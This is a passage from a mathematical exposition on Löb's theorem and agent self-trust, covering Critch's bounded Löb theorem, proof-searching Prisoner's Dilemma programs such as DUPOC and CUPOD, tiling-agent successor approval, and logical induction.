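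The mathematics is correct. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that such a theory can't express its own consistency in the usual way, because it has code numbers for only finitely many proofs. But an agent would still want to know that its successor's proofs are reliable, at least up to the length of the longest proof the successor could use.

An agent that kept PA would then need only one finite consistency statement. If no proof in the universe could exceed 10¹²⁰ symbols, the agent could set n to that number. By Pudlák's lower bound, again leaving aside the constant, the proof of that statement would need about 10¹¹⁵ symbols. The limit might have to be higher because, according to the book, an agent can construct a proof without holding all of it in memory at once.

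Hibbard's own theory avoids this bound, but his decision procedure needs even more resources. A universe with 10¹²⁰ bits has 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ possible states. A sentence about all of them becomes a list with that many parts, far too long to store in the universe it describes. Propositional systems can check their own consistency in polynomial size, but this doesn't help when the formulas themselves are so long.

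The book suggests replacing the lists with equations and short procedures, and accepts that an agent may then have to search for proofs and may fail to find some. The agent's theory is complete, but the agent can't prove everything in it. For the statements that matter most, the agent may do no better than an analyser that answers "unsure".

The agent is also part of the universe it reasons about. Suppose it could always predict in time what any machine in that universe would do. Someone could then build a machine that runs the agent's program to predict its own behavior and does the opposite. This machine is the program q again, and it needs only slightly more time and memory than the agent. The agent could rule it out by using so much of the universe that a second copy of its program wouldn't fit, but that would leave no room for a successor as capable as itself.

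Hibbard acknowledged this kind of limit, writing that an agent can't use its present resources to calculate what it would calculate with greater ones. He considered limits on memory and speed more serious than the logical problems of PA. He proposed that the agent learn from its own history how much better it does with more computing power. Researchers can similarly use the number of moves a chess program searches ahead to forecast its rating before anyone builds the faster version. The agent's history gives it a statistical estimate of how well its successor will do, which takes much less computation than a proof but can be wrong.

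## Löb's theorem for proof searches that always stop

Each of PA's proofs of □ₙφ → φ covers only one limit n. An agent that needs one proof that covers every limit is again subject to Löb's theorem. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for proof searches that always stop, and published it in a journal in 2019.

### A limit that is part of the sentence

Let T be a theory that contains PA, such as the one used by the agent with the robot arm. Let φ[k] be a formula about a number k. For each k, □ₖφ[k] is the sentence "φ[k] has a T-proof of at most k symbols". The bounded theorem is:

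> If T proves that □ₖφ[k] implies φ[k] for every k above some number k₁, then for every large enough k, T proves φ[k] in at most k symbols.

The number k limits the length of the proof and also appears in the sentence φ[k]. This makes the theorem useful for reasoning about programs, because a program's search limit is a number in its code. For example, φ[k] could be "the program with limit k cooperates", which is a different sentence for each k.

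Suppose instead that φ[k] is ⊥ for every k. The premise is then that T proves, in a single proof, that for every k above k₁ there is no T-proof of ⊥ with at most k symbols. By the theorem, T proves ⊥. So any theory that proves its own consistency up to every limit in a single proof is inconsistent.

Let φ be "pressing the red button is safe". If T proved, for all limits at once, that φ is true if it has a proof within the limit, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that pressing the button is safe. So agent A cannot approve a successor B that may choose any limit, even though each of B's searches would stop.

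### What the theory needs

Critch's proof relies on assumptions about how efficiently T can express things. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, list four:

- T can express every computable function, as PA can.
- Writing the number k takes a number of symbols proportional to its number of digits.
- T allows abbreviations for long formulas.
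- If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, T can prove this fact in a number of symbols proportional to n.

PA's basic notation fails the second condition because it writes 5 as 0 with five successor signs, so substituting k into a general theorem would take more than k symbols. Binary notation solves this problem. The fourth condition is the bounded form of D1 also used in Friedman's lower bound. T must be able to prove it in general, just as D3 requires PA to verify D1.

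Critch originally stated the theorem for a limit of f(k) symbols, where f can be any computable function that grows fast enough. *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (Stevens, 2016) quotes this form. The theorem would be false without the condition on growth. Let φ[k] be the false sentence k ≠ k, and let f(k) be half the number of binary digits in k. The sentence alone is longer than the limit, so no proof of it can fit. T can prove this for every k, so the premise is trivially true, but a consistent T never proves k ≠ k.

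### The proof

The proof uses a second limit, m, that is much smaller than k. Let m be the square of the number of binary digits in k, so that m is 400 when k is a million. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ[k] that T proves equivalent, for every k, to □ₘψ[k] → φ[k]. In words, ψ[k] is "if this sentence has a proof of at most m symbols, then φ[k]".

Suppose verifying a proof of n symbols takes about n¹⁶ symbols, the bound Duclaux and colleagues established. We can then carry out the following argument in T, where "large" means above some fixed number.

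1. Suppose that ψ[k] has a proof of at most m symbols.
2. T can verify that proof, so □ₘψ[k] has a proof of about m¹⁶ symbols.
3. ψ[k] and □ₘψ[k] together imply φ[k]. Joining their proofs gives a proof of φ[k] of about m + m¹⁶ symbols, plus a few for each digit of k.
4. If k is large, this total is less than k. So □ₖφ[k] is true.
5. By the premise of the theorem, φ[k] is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that □ₘψ[k] → φ[k] for every large k. This is equivalent to ψ[k], so T proves ψ[k] for every large k.
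7. The proof in line 6 covers all large k at once and has a fixed length. Putting in a particular k adds only a few symbols for each of its digits, so for large k the result has at most m symbols. T can prove this too, so it proves □ₘψ[k] for every large k.
8. From lines 6 and 7, T proves φ[k] for every large k. This is again one proof of fixed length, and putting in a particular k gives a proof of φ[k] of at most k symbols.

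The argument follows the standard proof of Löb's theorem but has to keep every proof within its limit. Line 7 needs m to grow faster than the number of digits in k, and line 4 needs m¹⁶ to stay below k. If we ignore the constants, m¹⁶ compares with k as follows:

| Binary digits in k | k | m | m¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10⁶ | 400 | about 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10,000 | 10⁶⁴ |
| 300 | about 10⁹⁰ | 90,000 | about 2 × 10⁷⁹ |

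With these choices, k has to be above about 10⁷⁷. If the work needed to verify a proof were proportional to the proof's length, line 4 would need only m to be below k, which is already true when k is 64. The 16th power therefore greatly increases the k this proof needs, but doesn't affect whether the theorem holds. A better choice of m would lower the 10⁷⁷ threshold somewhat.

Stevens thought the theorem might well be correct but doubted that anyone could apply it. PA has non-standard models, which are structures that satisfy its axioms but also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary natural number. Stevens worried that the threshold for k might be one of these, in which case no real program could reach it. But the threshold depends on the lengths of particular T-proofs, which are ordinary finite texts, so it is an ordinary number, though perhaps a huge one.

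### Two programs that read each other's code

The main application is to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Duclaux and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so players who can't see each other's choices have reason to defect, and both end up with 0.

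The players could instead be programs that read each other's code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither designer can gain by submitting something else. But one extra space in the code of either program makes both defect.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a more flexible program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which is also known as FairBot. DUPOC with limit k searches every text of up to k symbols for a T-proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It always halts because there are only finitely many texts to check. If T is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

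When DUPOC plays a program that always cooperates and k is 5, no proof fits, so DUPOC defects. Once k is large enough for the short proof that the opponent always cooperates, DUPOC cooperates too.

It is harder to see that two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other. In a blog post, *osgt is weird*, Critch leads readers towards the tempting but wrong answer that both defect. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so a proof seems to require an endless series of simulations, which a finite proof can't contain.

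Both outcomes seem to fit the code. If there is a short enough proof that the copies cooperate, they find it and cooperate, so the proof is correct. If there isn't, they defect, and unsurprisingly nobody can prove that they cooperate.

The bounded theorem shows that DUPOC cooperates with its copy if its limit is large enough. Let φ[k] be "DUPOC with limit k cooperates with its copy". T can prove □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k from DUPOC's code, because if φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. By the theorem, φ[k] has such a proof once k is large enough. Both copies find it and cooperate. The proof doesn't involve simulating either search, so the endless series never starts.

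Critch stresses that this kind of cooperation does not depend on how the opponent's code is written, whereas Tennenholtz's test requires identical code. An earlier version of DUPOC had no limit on its search and could run forever. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, credits the proof that two copies of this earlier version cooperate to a 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász and five others, including Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky.

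Here Löb's theorem helps the programs. Each copy can act on a proof of what the other will do, and neither has to prove that T is reliable. Undecidability plays no part, because both programs always halt and someone with enough time could find out what they do by running them.

However, DUPOC's success doesn't help agent A approve its successor. T can prove □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] here because DUPOC makes φ[k] true when it finds the proof. Finding a proof that an action is safe doesn't make the action safe, since the red button kills the puppy whether or not anyone has proved that pressing it is safe.

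### Programs that Löb's theorem makes defect

Unlike DUPOC, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect against it, and defects only if it finds one. Critch and colleagues point out that CUPOD with a limit of 10 symbols cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion symbols, it finds a proof and defects.

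For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. Let φ[k] be "CUPOD with limit k defects against its copy". If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, CUPOD finds it and defects, so T again proves □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k. By the theorem, such a proof exists when k is large, and each copy defects because it has correctly proved that the other will.

The outcomes for large k are:

| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
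|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | Only CUPOD cooperates |
| CUPOD | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only CUPOD cooperates | Both defect |

Critch and colleagues had left the match between DUPOC and CUPOD as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system with a symmetry argument that doesn't use Löb's theorem. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, and the same exchange turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions when they play each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so for every k, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

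A program called DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. Löb's theorem also shows that Critch and colleagues were wrong to state in their 2022 paper that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Their claim seems obvious, since DIMCID's cooperation would not make such an opponent defect.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program. Suppose T proves that DIMCID defects. Then a slightly longer proof in T shows "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the condition is false. DIMCID finds this longer proof and defects. So a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The result covers every opponent because the argument assumes nothing about how the opponent behaves.

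### Checking the theorem by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalised this subject in Lean 4 in 2026. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an earlier workshop paper on the project, covered nine programs. Its automated system reproved 40 of the 45 theorems about how pairs of them play. According to Levine, that work's version of Critch's theorem used a specially designed proof calculus. The later November paper uses PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect".

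The new version no longer has to assume any of Critch's four conditions. The fourth condition limits the work needed to verify a proof. Critch and colleagues assumed a proportional bound on that work, whereas the new version proves the polynomial bound of degree 16 used above.

The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 are for this one condition. Claude agents wrote most of the code over about two months, building on Saitou and Noguchi's library, and Lean checked every theorem.

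### When a program has to prove that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results for 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with itself. The results of the other nine depend on an unsolved question about finite consistency.

One of these involves a program that I will not give its full name; call it the troll. It cooperates with everyone except CUPOD.

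The troll searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is the same as CUPOD's, and defects if it finds one. DUPOC's code is different, so the troll finds no such proof against DUPOC and cooperates.

DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that the troll cooperates. T easily proves that the two codes differ. But an inconsistent theory would also prove that they are the same, so T has to rule out a proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long. A faces the same difficulty when it tries to prove that B won't press the red button.

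Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC finds its proof when k is large, then T can prove in slightly more than k symbols that no proof of slightly less than k symbols ends in a contradiction. Nobody knows whether T has such a short proof. Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound for theories like T rules out only proofs shorter than some small power of k. Both programs cooperate if the short proof of the troll's cooperation exists, and DUPOC defects otherwise.

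No theory can have a short enough proof for every failed search. Consider a program that searches the proofs in T of at most k symbols for a proof that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If T is sound, the program can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, and "this program defects" is a true sentence with no proof in T of at most k symbols, like the sentence δ in Friedman's argument.

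As with halting, proving that a search succeeds is therefore easier than proving that it fails. DUPOC cooperates with its copy because both searches succeed. PrudentBot, a more careful program, also needs a search to fail. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. The second test lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everyone.

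When two copies of PrudentBot meet, each has to prove that the other's search for a proof of cooperation would fail against a program that always defects. In the 2014 version, which had no limit on proof length, PrudentBot looked for this proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot instead uses a single theory and proofs of at most k symbols, whether two copies cooperate again depends on the unsolved question about consistency proofs.

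### How large the limit has to be

Duclaux and colleagues prove that two copies of DUPOC start to cooperate at some value of k, but nobody has calculated that value. The proof the copies need is short compared with k, since its length grows only with the number of digits in k. But a program that tries texts in alphabetical order could not reach it in any realistic time. Critch and colleagues chose this kind of search for simplicity and expect their results to hold for programs that search more cleverly.

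Levine reports that Critch's published proof also had a gap. GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine writes that to get an explicit threshold for cooperation, one must first establish the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, then use the repaired argument. This corresponds to line 4 of the proof above, where T itself has to prove that the combined length stays below k. It isn't enough for this to be true, because a limit f(k) could outgrow what verification requires without T being able to prove that it does.

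Levine's open problem is about the ordinary form of Löb's theorem, where □ puts no limit on proof length. Suppose T proves □P → P in k symbols. By Löb's theorem T also proves P, and Levine asks how long the shortest proof of P can be, in terms of k and the length of P. The standard proof uses the k-symbol proof of □P → P to derive ψ, then verifies that whole derivation to obtain □ψ, which adds length. If verification adds only polynomial length, the proof of P should have polynomial length too.

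Levine also asks for explicit constants. The theorem shows that some k is large enough, and the constants would show how large. As a first step, he suggests writing two simple programs that search for proofs in a weak theory and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for longer programs would indicate whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of their code.

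## Ways round Löb's theorem that leave halting undecidable

None of the methods for handling undecidable halting has removed Löb's theorem. We can also test the connection in the other direction, using the several ways researchers have found for a reasoner to trust itself to some extent. If undecidable halting were the source of Löb's theorem, these methods should answer halting questions that were open before.

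Avigad's parallel search shows that if a program can recognise a formal theory's axioms, and the theory never proves that a halting program runs forever, then some program runs forever but the theory can't prove that it does. This argument doesn't depend on what the theory proves about itself.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

In 1993 the computer scientist Dan Willard began publishing consistent theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. These theories do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

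Willard replaced addition and multiplication with operations whose results are never larger than their inputs, such as subtraction and division. His theories can still express 3 × 4 = 12 as a fact about dividing 12 by 4, but they lack the general statement that for every x and y there is a number x × y.

A text of n symbols has a code number of roughly n digits, so the code of two joined texts is about as large as the product of their separate codes. Condition D2 states that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can always be joined into a proof of ψ. PA can prove this because it proves that products exist. A theory that can't prove that products exist can't show in the usual way that the joined proof exists, so Löb's argument fails at line 5, which joins two arbitrary proofs.

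Dropping multiplication isn't quite enough to avoid Löb's theorem, because a theory that proves every number has a successor can still define a smaller collection of numbers in which products exist, and Gödel's argument works there. Willard blocks this either by also giving up the statement that every number has a successor, or by considering only tableau proofs, which can't use lemmas.

| The theory proves that every number has | Can it prove that no ordinary proof ends in a contradiction? | Can it prove this for tableau proofs? |
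|---|---|---|
| Not even a successor | Yes, for some theories | Yes, for some theories |
| A successor, and a sum with any other number | No | Yes, for some theories |
| A product with any other number as well | No | No, given a few more basic facts |

The consistency statement is itself an axiom, and amounts to "these axioms, including this one, do not lead to a contradiction". Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent. Willard used stronger mathematics to prove that his theories remain consistent.

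Willard's theories can prove their own consistency, but to do so they have to be very weak at reasoning about size. A theory that can't prove that every number has a square can't prove in general that a calculation of n² steps has a complete record. Willard's theories can still include, suitably reworded, every theorem of PA stating that a particular program never halts. The consistency axiom adds one more such fact, that the search for a contradiction in the theory itself never halts, but it gives no method for deciding whether other programs halt.

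### Changing what "provable" means

Another approach keeps PA and changes the formula that describes its proofs. Rosser's version, described earlier, ignores a proof of φ if a smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. PA can easily prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. Some number m codes a PA-proof of 0 ≠ 1, and PA can prove, case by case, that no number below m codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a code larger than m, so it would not count.

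PA has proved nothing about proofs beyond m. If PA were inconsistent, a proof of a contradiction could lie beyond m, and the new definition would not count it. Rosser's formula satisfies D1 if PA is consistent, so it must fail D2 or D3. Toshiyasu Arai showed in 1990 that some versions satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3.

An agent could make limited use of this. Suppose B moves the robot arm only after finding a T-proof that the move is safe, with no smaller T-proof that it is unsafe. A has a T-proof that pressing the red button is unsafe. If A checks every smaller candidate proof and finds no T-proof that pressing it is safe, A can prove that B will never press it. But A has to do this separately for each dangerous action, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of A's proof. A would have to do much of the work it wanted to hand over to B.

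In 1960, Solomon Feferman changed the description of PA's axioms so that an axiom counts only if it and all the axioms before it in a fixed list are consistent together. If PA is consistent, every axiom counts, so the theorems stay the same. PA proves each finite part of itself consistent, so it can prove, one axiom at a time, that each axiom counts.

PA can prove that Feferman's axioms are consistent because his definition excludes any axiom that would cause a contradiction. D1 and D2 hold, but D3 fails. To establish D3, PA would have to prove in general that if a sentence counts as an axiom, then PA proves that it does. But "these axioms are consistent" means that a search for a contradiction never halts, and PA doesn't prove every true statement of that kind. Feferman's definition doesn't help with halting, because a machine applying it directly would have to determine whether such searches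 never halt before it could use an axiom.

In both cases, the theory proves something that looks like its own consistency, but not the whole reflection principle. Richard Montague gave a general reason in 1963. Let P be any formula that satisfies D1, so that whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves Pφ. Suppose the theory also proves Pφ → φ for every φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to ¬PD.

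1. The theory proves PD → D, by assumption.
2. D implies ¬PD, so PD would imply ¬PD. The theory therefore proves ¬PD.
3. D is equivalent to ¬PD, so the theory proves D.
4. By D1, the theory proves PD, which contradicts line 2.

This proof uses neither D2 nor D3, so a theory that gives them up can keep at most part of the reflection principle. The proof also applies to Willard's theories, because they can confirm any particular proof.

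### Chains of successors that never run out

In the chain of theories described earlier, each agent can approve only a successor with a weaker theory, and the chain eventually ends. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described ways to avoid this.

One way round Löb's theorem uses an infinite sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂, .... Each Wₙ consists of T and, for each sentence φ, the axiom "if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and Wₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". If ZFC is consistent, a finite check shows for any particular n that no number up to n codes such a proof. So for every n and each sentence φ, Wₙ proves that if Wₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ is true.

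The theories are consistent because PA can't rule out that some number m codes a contradiction in ZFC. If there were such a number, the axiom of Wₘ would have no effect, and the chain would be an ordinary finite one ending at m. But Gödel's second theorem implies that no endless chain of this kind can consist of sound theories. Each Wₙ can formalize this argument, so it proves that the chain ends, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is in fact consistent, every theory in the chain wrongly proves that the search for a contradiction in ZFC halts.

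The false belief can also affect what the agents do. Suppose they want someone to turn on the oven at some point, and each agent leaves this to its successors if it can prove that one of them will do it. Each agent can prove that the agent at step m will turn on the oven if no earlier agent has, because that agent has nobody left to rely on. There is no step m, so nobody ever turns it on. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

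The other construction, parametric polymorphism, keeps all the theorems true. Its theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and these axioms:

> If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The theorems are true for every natural number κ, by induction. When κ is 0, the axioms are vacuously true, so all the theorems are true. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, then φ(n) is true whenever φ(κ) is provable, so the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true when κ is n + 1.

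Let safe(b, n) mean that action b leads to no harm within n steps. A and B both act only on proofs of safe(b, κ) in this theory. A can now approve B as follows:

1. If B does b, then the theory proves safe(b, κ).
2. If κ > 0, then b leads to no harm within κ − 1 steps.
3. Switching on B takes one harmless step, so A's action leads to no harm within κ steps.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to show.

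B can approve a successor in the same way, and the theory never gets weaker. Since the theorems hold for every value of κ, we can conclude from outside the theory that no agent in the series will ever cause harm. The agents can't draw this conclusion, because the theory proves only that they will be safe for κ steps and doesn't specify how large κ is.

This causes trouble for goals without a counter. If A wants B to bake a cake, A can prove only "if κ > 0, then B bakes the cake". It can't prove κ > 0, since the theory also holds when κ is 0.

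Slepnev's successor agent also relies on counting. It accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than itself. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, Slepnev wondered whether the agent was related to parametric polymorphism, which he credited to Fallenstein.

Parametric polymorphism does not settle any new halting questions. Suppose the extended theory proves that some program never halts. This statement doesn't mention κ, so the proof still works if we replace κ with 0 throughout. The added axioms then have no effect, so we have a proof in the original theory.

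### Artemov's case for proving consistency one instance at a time

Artemov argues that PA does prove its own consistency, which he thinks can be expressed in other ways than by the sentence ¬□⊥. Consistency means that no text is a proof of 0 = 1, so he treats it as a series of statements: "text 0 is not such a proof", "text 1 is not such a proof" and so on.

He then gives a procedure that takes any text and returns a PA-proof that the text does not prove 0 = 1. It uses the truth definitions from PA's short finite consistency proofs, and PA can prove that the procedure works for every text.

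All the premises of Löb's theorem hold here. Artemov has replaced the sentence that, by Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove. The usual objection, as with finite consistency statements, is that PA proves that every instance has a proof but not that every instance is true.

The condition is also too easy to meet, since even PA with the false axiom □⊥ added meets it. For any text, a finite check shows whether the text is a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory. If it isn't, the check gives the required proof. If it is, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the required statement. So this theory "proves its consistency" in Artemov's form, although it also proves the usual formal statement that it is inconsistent. Artemov can reply that his procedure explains why PA's proofs are reliable, whereas a finite check doesn't. That is a reason to find his procedure more convincing, but the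 reason isn't that PA can verify the procedure.

Agent A can use proofs of separate instances only after B has produced a particular proof, and A could then check that proof directly. The statements about halting are just as weak, because each one concerns a finite text that a program can check.

### A probability for every sentence

A reasoner might assign probabilities to sentences instead of proving them. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to give such a reasoner accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Their reasoner assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ. The assignment is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem probability 1. The language also has a symbol ℙ that refers to P itself. The reflection principle is:

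> If a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < ℙ(φ) < b".

Here a and b are any fractions. If P(φ) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that ℙ(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The same holds for any narrower interval around 0.7, but the reasoner need not be certain that ℙ(φ) is exactly 0.7.

This small gap prevents a paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "ℙ(L) < 0.5". If P(L) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. P(L) is therefore exactly 0.5, and the reasoner thinks ℙ(L) is as likely as not to be just below 0.5. If it knew its own probabilities exactly, it would know that ℙ(L) is not below 0.5 and would have to give L probability 0.

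Christiano and his colleagues proved that a coherent P with this property exists. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because P has no sharp line between accepting a sentence and not accepting it, and because the reasoner knows its own probabilities only approximately.

The approximation has a strange consequence when the probability is 1. Let G be equivalent to "ℙ(G) < 1". By the same reasoning as before, P(G) can't be below 1, so it is 1. The reasoner is then certain that ℙ(G) < 1, which is false. It is also certain that ℙ(G) is above 0.9, 0.99 and every other fraction below 1. In effect, it believes that ℙ(G) is below 1 by an infinitely small amount.

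The principle also concerns only the probabilities P assigns now, and P is never updated. An agent that builds a successor wants to know whether to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet.

No program can calculate a coherent P, even roughly. A coherent P gives the sentence "M answers yes" probability 1 if the program M answers yes, and probability 0 if M answers no. A program that always halted and came within 0.25 of the right probability would therefore let us correctly guess the answer of every program that gives one. The argument about guessers in Aaronson's version of Rosser's theorem shows that this is impossible.

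### Logical induction

Logical induction replaces this ideal P with an algorithm whose probabilities improve over time. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Critch and Taylor, published it in 2016. They proved theorems about both halting and self-trust for the same algorithm, so the two can be compared unusually directly.

Philosophers often justify the laws of probability by imagining a bookmaker. If your probabilities violate these laws, the bookmaker can offer you bets that you would accept but that are guaranteed to lose you money. Demski and colleagues point out that this bookmaker must know all the logical consequences of what you believe. Logical induction requires only that such bets be hard to find.

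On day n, the algorithm gives each sentence φ it considers a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, like the price of a share that pays 1 if φ turns out to be true. A separate program gradually lists the theorems of a base theory such as PA. A trader is a polynomial-time program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues described an algorithm that meets this condition, but it is far too slow to use.

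"Logical Induction" proves three theorems about halting. Each concerns an infinite sequence of program-input pairs, one for each day, that a program can generate efficiently.

| The sequence | What happens to the prices |
|---|---|
| Every program halts | The price of "program n halts" on day n approaches 1 |
| The base theory proves of each program that it never halts | The price of "program n halts" on day n approaches 0 |
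| No program halts, whether or not the base theory can prove it | For every computable function f, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" on day n approaches 0 |

In the third theorem, f(n) can be an exponential tower of n twos, so the inductor gives the right answer long before anyone could run the program for that many steps. It learns to do this because a trader could otherwise make an unlimited profit from its mistakes. If the price were above 0.1 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a share on some of those days, wait each time until the theorem lister confirmed that the program hadn't halted within the limit, and keep the money.

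The inductor learns to expect that programs which never halt won't halt, but this doesn't solve the halting problem, because the theorem gives no day by which the price is reliable. A price of 0.01 today may be about to settle at 0, or may rise to 1 tomorrow when the program halts. A much simpler program also gets every halting question right eventually. It answers "does not halt" until the program being tested halts, and then changes its answer. Nobody can use it to decide halting, because nobody knows whether an answer of "does not halt" is final.

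The theorem's time limit also matters. Let C be the program that searches for a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, the price of "C halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for every computable f, but the price of "C halts", with no time limit, settles above 0. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that the price of every sentence the base theory doesn't refute settles above 0.

The self-trust theorem compares today's prices with those on a later day f(n). It covers any efficiently generated sequence of sentences φₙ. Roughly, for any probability p:

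Today the inductor gives φₙ a probability of at least about p, conditional on giving it a probability above p on the later day f(n).

The exact statement uses a gradual cut-off around p instead of a sharp one, and it holds more and more closely as n grows. This is the kind of trust that A wanted in B. The inductor doesn't know what it will conclude later, but it expects its later conclusions to be about as reliable as their probabilities suggest.

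We can see why by imagining a trader again. Suppose p is 0.8. The trader buys shares that pay 1 if φₙ is true and the later price is above 0.8. For each of these, it sells 0.8 of a share that pays 1 if the later price is above 0.8. If the inductor does not trust its later prices, the trader receives more for the shares it sells than it pays for the shares it buys. If the later price is 0.8 or lower, both bets are worth nothing. If it is above 0.8, the trader can sell its share of φₙ for more than the 0.8 it owes. The trader makes money in both cases, so the inductor must eventually stop offering these prices.

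When φₙ is ⊥, the theorem implies that the inductor comes to expect its price for 0 = 1 on day f(n) to be at most p. This resembles a statement of its own consistency, but it concerns one later day at a time and never becomes a certainty about all of them. Similarly, the inductor learns to expect that PA has no proof of a contradiction in at most f(n) symbols, while its probability for ¬□⊥ stays below 1.

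Sentences like L don't cause a contradiction. If φₙ is equivalent to "today's price of φₙ is below 0.5", the price approaches 0.5, and the inductor is uncertain which side of 0.5 it is on. In a proof system, each sentence is either proved or not proved, and Löb's argument depends on a proof being certain evidence of itself. A price that the inductor can only estimate doesn't satisfy D1 in that exact form.

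The inductor can therefore trust its later judgements without being able to decide halting, and neither result depends on the other. In both cases the theorems describe only its long-run behaviour, with no bound on how long that takes to appear, but an agent about to replace itself would want to know that its trust is justified now.

### Agents that see no reason to change themselves

Trusting later beliefs is not enough to establish trust in later actions. Demski and colleagues define trust between agents in terms of preference, so that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. Under this definition, the first agent does not have to prove that every action of the other is safe.

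Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent considers each possible observation separately and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs, without updating them on the observation.

Such an agent may have good reason to change itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It knows which attempt it is on. Two green choices earn it $10, two red ones earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If it believes on each attempt that it will probably choose red on the other, red is the better choice, and it earns $5. It would earn more by making itself choose green both times.

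Their main theorem therefore assumes that problems like this don't occur. It states that the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. Suppose that a modification would force the agent to do b when it later observes o. The proof compares the expected utility of the available choices:

1. Making the modification is worth the same as only pretending to make it and then doing b at o anyway.
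2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and an action at o.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that if it leaves the choice at o to its own decision rule.
4. It knows that it will use this rule at o, so it can simply act now without modifying itself.

The agent needs to know how it will choose at o, but not which action it will choose. Line 3 is still a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem is also limited to modifications that change one later choice and can't lead to further modifications.

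The calculations require the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest that the 2013 work on probabilistic reflection could make this consistent, though no computer could carry it out. Reflective oracles, a related idea from MIRI, let a program look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that this wouldn't solve the original problem, because an agent that can foresee everything its successor will do has no need to trust it.

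Logical induction is more realistic but hard to combine with this theory. The inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that always acted on its original beliefs would act on very bad ones. The inductor also has prices for only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence that lists all those prices is longer than any of the priced sentences. Demski and colleagues describe a modification by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the second problem, but they only conjecture that a tiling theorem will follow.

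According to Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026), a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. The earlier paper, *Understanding Trust*, treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works.

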